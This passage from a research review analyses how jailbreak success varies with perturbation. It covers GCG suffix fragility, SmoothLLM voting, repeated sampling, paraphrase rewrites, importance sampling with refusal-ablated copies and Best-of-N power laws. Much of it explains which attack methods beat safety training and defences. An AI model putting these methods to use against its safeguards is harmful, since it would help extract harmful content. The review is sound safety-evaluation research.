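| 2 | 15.1% | 17.5% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 4.8% |

Over the first six scattered changes, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.38 per character. This slope is almost the same as in the invented example of twenty edits, where no single edit moved the probability by more than about 0.10. On this evidence, the average probability of success falls steeply as characters change, but it passes through many intermediate values.

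In the top row of the table, where no characters are changed, both curves should give the success rate of the untouched suffixes, but they differ by ten percentage points. The fits are therefore least trustworthy at the first edits, which is where a sharp drop would appear.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra say attack success falls more slowly for patches because some patches miss the important tokens or land outside the suffix. Much of the difference may also come from counting changed characters, since the model processes tokens. A GCG suffix has 20 tokens by default, which is nearly five characters per token at the lengths Robey and colleagues report. Changing ten adjacent characters therefore affects about three tokens, while changing ten scattered ones affects about eight. Changing three scattered characters also affects about three tokens, and it leaves a success rate of 10.8%, close to the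 9.6% for a ten-character patch. So success may fall about equally sharply per affected token for both kinds of change.

### Choosing k for a 5% risk

Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose replacing the strict assumption with a probabilistic one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak still succeeds with probability at most ε when random alterations change at least k of the suffix's characters. Setting ε to zero restores the strict requirement that the jailbreak fail after every such alteration.

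Suppose an organisation running Llama 2 accepts a residual risk of 5%. It needs the smallest k for which 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 is at most 0.05. The exponential falls to the required 0.037/0.292, or about 0.127, at k = 5.49, so the organisation sets k = 6. For patches the same calculation gives k = 28, because the floor is 4.3 percentage points, which leaves only 0.7 for the exponential term.

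The defence then adds its vote. If α is the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, and N is the number of copies, the defence succeeds with this probability:

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence alters 24 characters at random. At least six of these are in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.93. With ten copies, the attack succeeds only about once in 50,000 tries.

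That last figure is right only if the 5% risk applies to each suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated that risk from an average across suffixes. If 5% of suffixes survived every alteration and the other 95% survived none, the average would be the same, and the vote would let 5% of attacks through.

### How a floor can coexist with "below 1%"

In the fitted curves, 2% of attacks still work after ten scattered character changes, and nearly 10% still work after a ten-character patch. Robey and colleagues reported less than 1% for about the same amount of damage. Most of the difference is probably because their figure seems to describe majority votes across several damaged copies of a prompt, not single damaged suffixes. According to their appendix, they produced the chart behind the figure by running the SmoothLLM defence itself, with two to ten copies.

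A vote makes a big difference at these rates. If each altered copy has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least six out of ten will work is only 0.015%. Even at 20% per copy, the attack passes the vote just 0.6% of the time. The same effect made the majority verdict jump in the example of twenty edits, and here it makes moderately fragile suffixes look hopeless.

Results for the defence with only two copies show more clearly what happens to a single damaged prompt. With 10% of the characters changed, the attack still succeeded on Vicuna 13.9% of the time for scattered replacements and 39.8% for patches. On Llama 2, it succeeded between 2.8% of the time for insertions and 11.0% for patches. The attack has to work on both copies, so these figures understate the success rate for one copy. For patches on Vicuna, the single-copy rate must lie between 39.8% and 63%, the square root of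 39.8%. Some of those patches missed the suffix because the defence alters the whole prompt, but the success rate is still too high for a suffix that fails whenever a tenth of it changes.

The floors may also be partly an artefact of the judge. For GCG, Robey and colleagues counted a response as a jailbreak if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. When they damaged prompts heavily, the models often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words, and judges of this kind tend to score that as a success. Kumarappan and Mehrotra, who followed the same set-up, note that the floor varies with how the jailbreak detector handles each model's outputs. Some of the attacks that seem to survive 20 or 30 changed characters may have produced only confused replies.

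With scattered replacements and voting over more than six copies, success fell below 1% on both models, so hardly any suffix survived most of its random alterations. The success that remains on the decay curves is therefore more likely to come from many suffixes that each survive occasional alterations than from a few that survive nearly all of them.

### What an average over suffixes can hide

An average over many requests can look smooth even when each request switches abruptly, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra's explanation of the exponential shape implies that this is happening here. They suggest that each suffix relies on a few critical characters, and that changing any of these breaks the suffix while changing the others does little. If each random change has probability p of hitting a critical character, the suffix survives i changes with probability (1 − p)^i, which decays exponentially.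 The fitted rate of 0.376 corresponds to p = 0.31.

On this account every suffix has a cliff, which comes when the first critical character changes.

The same curve could also arise if every token adds a little to the log-odds of compliance and suffixes differ in how far they exceed what is needed. Suffixes that barely work would fail after one or two changes, while stronger ones would last longer. With the right mix of suffixes, the average would still decay exponentially, even though each suffix loses strength gradually. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to damage one suffix step by step and sample many responses at every step.

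Some evidence weakly favours gradual loss. *Mask-GCG* (2025) trained a mask to identify which tokens in a suffix matter, and classed about 83% of suffix tokens as high-impact. If each of those tokens were indispensable, changing a single character would break a suffix more than 80% of the time, well above the 31% implied by the fitted curve. It seems more likely that most tokens help without being essential. The comparison is loose, though, because the two figures come from different experiments and the curve is unreliable at the first edit.

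### Narrow for the suffix, broad for the request

Although suffixes break easily, many also work on requests that played no part in the search. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. The suffixes came from 300 searches, each aimed at a single request, and included both intermediate and final versions. The researchers combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts, and scored the model's greedy responses with a trained classifier.

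Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this share a suffix's universality. In a later comparison of ordinary GCG suffixes, each again made for one request, average universality was 2% on Llama-3.1-8B, 11% on Gemma2-2B and 35% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Fragility and universality are compatible because they concern different edits. A suffix can fail when a few of its characters change, yet still work when it is attached to a different request. The region of prompts that produce harmful outputs can therefore be very thin along changes to the suffix and long along changes to the request.

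Ben-Tov and colleagues' account of how the suffixes work helps explain this shape. Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to those tokens, nearly all the successful jailbreaks failed. When they copied the attention outputs at those positions from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

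Successful suffixes dominated what these formatting tokens received, while the harmful request contributed much less than usual. If the request has little effect on the model's processing at the point where its reply begins, replacing the request may make little difference. The exact tokens of the suffix matter much more because they produce this dominance.

More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.55 in one of Gemma2-2B's later layers. The relationship held even among only the attempts that ended in refusal. So prompts that were all refused still differed by degrees inside the model, and some were much closer to success than others. This supports the view that suffix strength varies gradually, although a correlation across suffixes is weaker evidence than damaging one suffix step by step.

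### Why suffixes exaggerate the sharpness of the boundary

Adversarial suffixes are a highly unusual sample of prompts. With the default settings, GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce a single one. Almost any random change to the best of that many candidates will make it worse, even if the model's behavior varies smoothly with the prompt, because its tokens were chosen for how well they work together. The fragility of a suffix therefore describes only the area around an extreme point. Most of the boundary between refusal and compliance lies among ordinary prompts, where the change could be much more gradual.

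PAIR is an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in ordinary language until another complies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that as more characters change, PAIR's success rate falls more slowly than GCG's and levels off at a higher level. Robey and colleagues tested both attacks on Vicuna with the same defence, using ten copies of each prompt and changing 5% of the characters. Success fell from 58% to 1% for GCG but only from 82% to 47% for PAIR.

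Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found even less fragility in more recent models. They tried 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts relied on role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing. The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM changing 10% of the characters. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts when undefended, so the comparison depends mainly on the other two. Success on Granite 4.1 fell from 56% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and on Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 38%.

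Pratap and colleagues attribute the rise on Phi-4 to noise that tips a borderline model towards compliance. The vote could also contribute, because it makes a prompt that works on most attempts succeed almost every time.

These prompts were selected too, since people share jailbreaks that work. But people chose the words for their meaning, which survives a few typos, whereas GCG optimises the exact tokens, which typos change. Prompts seem to be fragile mainly to changes in the property someone optimised, so the collapse of damaged suffixes is poor evidence about how models respond to small changes in general. Random variations of a request that nobody has optimised are a fairer test.

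### Suffixes on newer models

Suffixes are also sensitive to changes in the model. Those that Robey and colleagues found for Llama 2 did not work on Vicuna, and those found for Vicuna did not work on Llama 2. Zou and colleagues had reported 34.5% success on GPT-4 with suffixes found on Vicuna, but Robey and colleagues got only 5.6% when they tried to reproduce this soon afterwards. Robey and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched the model.

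Direct searches on later open models have had mixed results. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates, as judged by GPT-4o, of 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When responses were judged only by how they began, the rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B rose to 93.3%, so almost a third of those apparent successes contained nothing that GPT-4o considered harmful.

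*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports experiments that optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful prompts for each of three models. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.28 on new prompts, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 scored below 0.05 even on the prompts used in the search. The Qwen models complied but wrote about unrelated subjects such as fitness tips. Perhaps the suffix obscured so much of the request that it removed the harmful content along with the refusal.

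Related evidence comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG to this setting by optimising strings on both sides of the hidden instruction. The attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 45.2% for a method that writes its injections in ordinary language. Strings optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Hijacking an agent is a different task from overcoming a refusal, but this result again suggests that optimised strings fit one model closely.

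Better searches can still find suffixes that work on recent models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed search methods that reached 80% success on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for safety, compared with 48% for the best existing method. When one search has a low success rate, there may therefore still be harmful regions that it didn't reach.

None of these results on newer models includes a decay curve for damaged suffixes. The half-lives of 1.8 and 6.2 characters come from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that their fitted values may not hold for other models or attacks.

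## What happens when the same request is reworded or repeated

The simplest way to probe a boundary with ordinary prompts is to send the same request again. The responses can vary even when the wording doesn't, so a rewording matters only if it changes them more than repetition does.

### Repeating a request 20 times

Larsen had four small open models respond to 876 harmful requests without any jailbreak, 20 times each, five at each of four temperatures. For 32% of the requests, Llama 3.1 8B's responses received more than one of the judge's three labels (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance).

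A flip rate like this depends on the number of tries. If every request had a 2% chance of a stray label on each try, 33% of them would flip at least once in 20 tries, even though the model would behave almost identically every time. The Llama results show more variation than that. On 14.3% of requests, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses, which would almost never happen if stray labels were that rare. The responses were still mostly predictable, with a single response matching the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of requests.

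The table gives the share of requests whose five responses at a single temperature received more than one label. Pooling responses from all four temperatures could overstate how often labels vary, because a model might always refuse a request at one temperature and always answer it at another.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
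| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Flips become more common as the temperature rises, although Qwen 3 levels off at about 18%. Requests with an intermediate probability of a harmful response would produce this pattern. If every request's probability were very close to 0 or 1, its five responses would nearly always agree, even at temperature 1.

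Many of the mixed results come from ambiguous requests. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Safety training may leave it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. The boundary could be sharper for plainly dangerous requests, though 22% is still a high rate of instability for hacking requests.

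### Two judges, two flip rates

The 32% flip rate comes from a judge built on Llama 3.1 70B. When Larsen had Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same responses, the rate was 27.3%.

The two judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Claude labelled 2,520 responses as at least partly compliant that the Llama judge had labelled as refusals, while the reverse happened only 203 times. A stricter judge effectively moves the cut-off between refusal and compliance, so different requests end up close to it.

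Larsen also recalculated the flip rate for these two models using only the responses on which both judges agreed, and it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter removes judging errors, but it also removes responses that really are borderline, so the 9.3-point drop can't be attributed to judging errors alone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar problem from a test in which a model answered each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. The success rate differed sharply between evaluation procedures.

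### Sixty prompts to ChatGPT

Larsen's models are small and open. The best-known repetition test of a deployed product comes from *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group's researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They sent each one 20 times, through OpenAI's programming interface (API), to the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT, at temperature 1. They labelled the 1,200 responses by hand and counted 638 (53%) as harmful, meaning that the answer could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. Some prompts asked for fairly general information, so a harmful label doesn't always mean that a safeguard failed.

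The average rate of harmful responses was 53%, but it varied widely between prompts. Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced any harmful responses, so those 36 account for all 638 of them. That is 89% of their 720 tries. The other 24 prompts produced none in 20 tries each, although a prompt with a harm probability as high as 14% would also produce none 5% of the time.

Johnson and Huo attribute the mixed outcomes in this test to chance in prompts close to a boundary, which may be right for some of them. But only 82 of the 720 responses were harmless, so most of the 36 prompts were probably much more likely than not to produce a harmful response. Most of the variation is between prompts, and the test can't show how quickly the probability of harm changes between two similar prompts, because the 60 prompts were requests for different things.

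When the researchers used the same prompts in conversations in the ChatGPT app, 45 of the 60 led to a harmful response, up from 36. They suggest that hidden instructions or settings in the app made the model more compliant. But in the app, each prompt also followed earlier exchanges, and the researchers pushed back against refusals, for example by claiming that the request was for a presentation. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), which used multi-step attacks, found that harmful-response rates ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer one. Repeating a prompt through an API therefore gives weak evidence of how an app built on the same model will respond.

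### Ten thousand responses to each request

Twenty tries are too few to reliably detect a harm probability of one in a thousand. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests, again without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
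| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These numbers can be used to estimate how harm probabilities are distributed. A request with a harm probability of about 0.7/N has an even chance of producing at least one harmful response in N tries. The number of requests that have produced harm after N tries is therefore roughly the number with a harm probability above 0.7/N. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 11% within 100 tries. Combined with the 74% after 10,000 tries, this means that around 60% of requests have a harm probability between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 140.

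For all five models, the count rose steadily as the number of samples grew. If a model always refused some requests and usually answered the rest, the count would jump early and then stay flat. The steady rise counts against such a two-way split, but mainly on the log-odds scale. On an ordinary probability scale, most of these requests would be close to zero.

Rare errors by the judge could explain part of this result. A judge that wrongly labelled one refusal in 10,000 as harmful would give at least one harmful verdict in 10,000 tries to 63% of requests that the model always refused. But only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B received at least one harmful verdict, so the judge's average error rate on Olmo's refusals can't be much above 1 in 50,000. At that rate, errors would explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, unless Llama's refusals are much harder to judge than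 Olmo's.

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more requests after 1,000 samples per request.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also found harmful responses at every temperature it tested. Its estimates of failure probability started near zero and settled only after a moderate number of samples. This is expected when failures are rare, because most small samples contain no failures.

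### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of computation, and it still misses responses much rarer than one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sampled from a different model that often produces harmful responses, then corrected the estimate for the difference between the two models.

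1. They make an unsafe copy of the model by partly removing its refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, while the copy runs.
2. They keep the copy close to the original. At each token they can blend the two models' probabilities, and after a set number of tokens they can let the original model finish the response.
3. They choose how much to steer, how much to blend and when to switch, using 10% of the requests. The aim is to find the settings that give the least variable estimates.
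4. They sample responses from the copy, and the judge labels each one.
5. They multiply each harmful response by a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Harmless responses count as zero. The average over all the responses is the estimate.

In symbols, with k responses x₁ to x_k, the original model's probabilities p and the copy's probabilities q:

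estimated harm probability = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model produces a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe copy does so 20% of the time. If each harmful response is 2,000 times as likely under the copy, it gets a weight of 0.0005. A sample of 500 responses from the copy will contain about 100 harmful ones, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. A tester who sampled 500 responses from the original model instead would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

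The weight for a whole response is the product of the ratios for each token. Over hundreds of tokens, small differences between the two models can compound into very large ones, and a few responses may then dominate the average. Letting the original model finish the response helps because every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1.

Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 1,000 weighted responses generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct ones. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to test closed products.

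### Twenty-five ordinary rewrites

Angell and colleagues could measure harm probability separately for each wording of a request because their method of estimating it needed less computation. They asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to paraphrase the 313 requests. It refused four and wrote 25 paraphrases of each of the other 309. The researchers asked only for paraphrases and did not try to find wordings that would get past safeguards.

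The rewrites often changed harm probability by several orders of magnitude. The table gives the estimates for two requests, chosen at random as examples. The last column shows the change in log-odds. For comparison, the twenty edits in the invented path changed the log-odds by 8 in total.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
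| 1 | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 | 19.5 |
| 1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 | 9.2 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | undefined |
| 2 | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 12.4 |
| 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 14.9 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 8.3 |

Picking the most harmful of 25 rewrites overstates the effect of a typical one. If the logarithms of the harm probabilities follow a bell curve, the highest of 25 will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. A gap of four orders of magnitude, as for Llama on Request 1, would then suggest that a typical rewrite still differs from the average by about two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.

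The highest of 25 noisy estimates will also tend to be an overestimate. To check for this, the researchers took 100 requests and drew 100 ordinary samples from the unmodified model for each original and for its most harmful rewrite. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewrite on Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% on Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B. So the differences between wordings are real, and many are large enough to find without importance sampling.

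### Can anyone measure a probability of 10⁻¹²?

The size of the largest jumps is much less certain. If the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 is right, direct sampling would produce about one harmful response in 200 billion, too few to confirm the estimate in practice. Even much larger probabilities can be measured only roughly with 10,000 responses. If ten of them are harmful, the estimate is 0.001 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If none are, the true probability could still be as high as 0.0003.

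Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with direct sampling only on requests for which direct sampling had found harm, and they raised any estimate below one in a million to that value. The comparison therefore supports importance sampling down to probabilities of roughly one in 10,000, but it doesn't test it at one in 10 million or one in a trillion.

Many of the smallest estimates are also probably too low. Importance sampling is correct on average over many runs, but a single run can miss the kind of harmful response that the original model is most likely to give. If the unsafe copy usually phrases its harmful answers in a way that the original almost never would, most runs will give a tiny estimate and an occasional run will give a much larger one. The estimate of exactly 0 for Qwen on Request 1 is presumably an example, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero.

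It is safer to treat all of these values as too small to measure. If the original wordings had harm probabilities of 0.0003, the highest value consistent with 10,000 harmless responses, Phi-4's jump on Request 1 would shrink from a factor of 300 million to a factor of five. On Request 2, the rewrites would still raise harm probability more than 600-fold on all three models, so the case for steepness doesn't depend on the most extreme numbers.

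### Refusals by GPT-4 models

Researchers have no access to the weights of closed models, so studies of those models mostly count refusals. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) started with 66 malicious requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, and used 25 variations of each. The variations gave the model a role, changed the scale of the request, added constraints, or made the request hypothetical or more abstract. Heverin labelled the responses by hand and counted partial or full compliance as an escape from refusal.

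GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 5.3% of the variations, and GPT-4o failed to refuse 4.4%. But 31.8% of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 27.7% of those to GPT-4o had at least one variation that the model failed to refuse.

The escapes were concentrated in certain requests. All 87 of GPT-4.1's escapes came from 21 requests, and about one in six variations of those requests escaped. The rate was almost the same for GPT-4o's 18 vulnerable requests. If every variation had the same 5.3% chance of escaping, 74% of the requests to GPT-4.1 would have had at least one escape in 25 tries.

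This pattern could arise even if wording had no effect. If each vulnerable request had a 16% chance of an escape however it was phrased, it would pass the initial check for refusal 84% of the time, then produce at least one escape in 25 further tries 99% of the time. Because each variation got only one response, the study's results can't be used to separate the effect of wording from that of trying 25 more times. Sending each original request 25 times would have provided a baseline.

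Heverin's other results suggest that wording had a small effect. Results differed across the five types of variation by more than chance would explain, but the effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) was under 0.09 for both models. The type of content requested mattered more. GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 24% of requests for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, and GPT-4o failed to refuse 16%, while both models refused every request for malware code.

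### Refusals of harmless requests

A boundary can also be unstable on its harmless side, where a model refuses requests it should answer. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky and generated five paraphrases of each. They tested nine models at temperature 0 and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of the prompts. Seven of the other models, including GPT-4o-mini and OpenAI's o3, refused between 1.9% and 8.2%.

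To test whether these refusals were consistent, they devised a measure called the confusion rate. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and each accepted one by comparing token embeddings, token probabilities and perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model). The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score is at least 0.75.

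Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with the same refusal rate can have very different boundaries. The contrast is probably much weaker than the gap in confusion rates, because a threshold has again exaggerated a modest difference. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, each with a spread of less than 0.04, so the 0.75 cut-off falls near the middle of Mistral's scores and above nearly all of Qwen's.

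The confusion rate also doesn't measure how often rewording a request changes the model's decision. The five accepted prompts needn't be paraphrases of the refused one, and the score measures differences in processing rather than counting contradictory decisions. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts, so at most a quarter of the 2,000 groups of paraphrases could contain both a refusal and an acceptance, and only if every refusal fell in a different group. If the refusals were concentrated in the same groups, the share could be close to zero.

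In an earlier study, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) gave ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) 11,000 ordinary classification questions at temperature 0. Adding a single space to the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of the answers, but changed overall accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Some of those answers might have changed without the space, since the model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. The questions had nothing to do with refusals, but the study made "butterfly effect" a common name for large effects of tiny edits, and Heverin uses the term for refusals.

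### Whether the rewrites kept the meaning

These results are worrying only if the rewrites preserved the meaning of the original request, since a model that responds differently to a different request is working as intended. The rewrites preserved the meaning to varying degrees.

Heverin's variations are the least like paraphrases. Asking for a high-level description instead of working detail is a milder request, and a model could reasonably answer it. Anonto and colleagues set a loose standard for paraphrases, accepting any whose embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original. Some of their rewrites deliberately softened or hardened key words, and they describe a group of 436 prompts as having drifted in meaning.

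Angell and colleagues judged their rewrites to be generally equivalent to the originals, and most of their published examples support this. But one rewrite dropped the user's admission of an intent to deceive, and another dropped an explicit mention of violence. Models may answer a softer request more often partly because the answer is less harmful.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) graded Gemma-4-31B's responses to reworded requests against the original requests. The model answered many more requests when they were indirect than when they were blunt, and two graders still rated the answers to most of these additional requests as harmful.

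*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found contrasting evidence in five Qwen3.5 models, using harmful prompts that they had refused. Substituting words lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 20 percentage points, but the share of responses rated harmful rose by less than 3 points. Most of the prompts that were no longer refused still did not get harmful answers, so for these models a flip rate based on refusals would greatly overstate how often rewording produces harm.

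### Steep or rugged

The results from repeating prompts rule out a simple threshold with certain refusal on one side and certain compliance on the other, because too many prompts give mixed results and the probability of harm varies over too many orders of magnitude. The results from rewording prompts rule out a gradual change in that probability, at least if one paraphrase counts as a small step. The remaining possibilities are that the probability changes steeply as the wording changes, or that it rises and falls irregularly.

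On a steep but orderly surface, some property of the wording, such as bluntness, would push harm probability in the same direction for most models. The Gemma-4 result fits this pattern. The most harmful wording would be hard to predict on a rugged surface, and would differ from model to model. For Request 1, a different rewrite was the most harmful for each of the three models. For Request 2, the same rewrite was the most harmful for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, but a different one was for Llama-3.1-8B. Two requests are far too few to draw a firm conclusion, but they suggest a mix of the two patterns.

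Comparing whole paraphrases also misses the wordings between them. Llama's most harmful rewrite of Request 2 differs from the original by only four near-synonym substitutions, which together add 14.9 to the log-odds. One word might account for nearly all of that increase, or each might add about 3.7. In the second case, harm probability would stay below 0.01 through the first three substitutions and jump to 0.28 with the last. A tester who tracked only the probability would see a tipping point at the fourth word, even though all four had contributed equally to the log-odds. Estimating harm probability for the 14 wordings in between would show which of these is true.

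## How success grows with many random variations of a prompt

Twenty-five paraphrases cover only a few of the wordings near a request. Best-of-N jailbreaking covers thousands by making small random changes to the text and sending one version after another until the model gives a harmful response. Unlike adversarial suffixes, these changes are not optimised. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of N versions works.

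Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and tested it on 159 harmful requests. They shuffled letters within words, switched capitals at random and altered a few characters, and sampled responses at temperature 1. With one try and no changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. With 10,000 versions of each request, the success rate was 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 89% on GPT-4o. With 100 versions, it was 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

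Some of this increase comes from trying again. But on three of the models, trying 500 noisy versions of each request produced at least one harmful response for 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the original wording 500 times. So spelling changes affect the probability of a harmful response even when the request stays readable.

Random variations of a prompt rarely change the probability of a harmful output from near 0 to near 1. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful variation another 100 times, it produced harmful output only about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A typical variation probably succeeds less often, since each of these had already succeeded once. At temperature 0, the same variations tended to succeed every time or fail every time, as one would expect when greedy decoding turns a gradual change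 in probability into an abrupt change in output.

### How exponentials average into a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law in N:

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Once most requests have been broken, the left-hand side is close to the share still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in N divides that share by the same factor, 10^b. For text, curves fitted to the first 1,000 versions predicted the success rate at 10,000 versions with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

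*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this regular curve comes from averaging over requests, so it does not show that harm probability changes smoothly around each one. If each version of a request succeeds with probability p, all N versions fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. The paper's reanalysis of the Best-of-N data found this exponential decay for each request, although the average over requests followed a power law.

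The power law comes from the mixture of easy and hard requests. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, it appears with exponent b exactly when the density of very resistant requests, those with p near 0, is proportional to p^(b−1).

A hypothetical set of 630 requests illustrates this. In it, 320 requests have p = 0.1, and each further group is half as large and has a tenth of the previous group's p: 160 requests at 0.01, 80 at 0.001, and so on down to 10 at one in a million. The table shows how many requests should still be unbroken.

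| Versions tried per request | All 630 requests | The 80 with p = 0.001 | The 10 with p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 596 | 79.9 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 405 | 79.2 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 201 | 72.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 43 | under 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 16 | under 0.01 | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 | under 0.01 | 3.7 |
| 10,000,000 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Between 10 and 10,000 versions, each tenfold increase roughly halves the number of unbroken requests, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. No single group of requests follows this power law. For example, almost none of the 80 requests in the third column break within the first 100 versions, but all of them have broken by 10,000.

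Real requests also differ widely in how easily they break. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same kind of text noise succeeded on 4.3% of individual tries against Gemma-2-9B. If every request had that success rate, 100 tries per request would break 98.7% of them, but they broke only 62%. On Llama-3.1-8B, 11.3% of tries succeeded and 100 tries broke 89% of requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 17.4% and 92%. With equal success rates across requests, 100 tries would have broken practically all of them on both models. Much of the variation seems to come from the requests themselves, because Hughes and colleagues found that requests that were hard to break on one model were usually hard to break on others.

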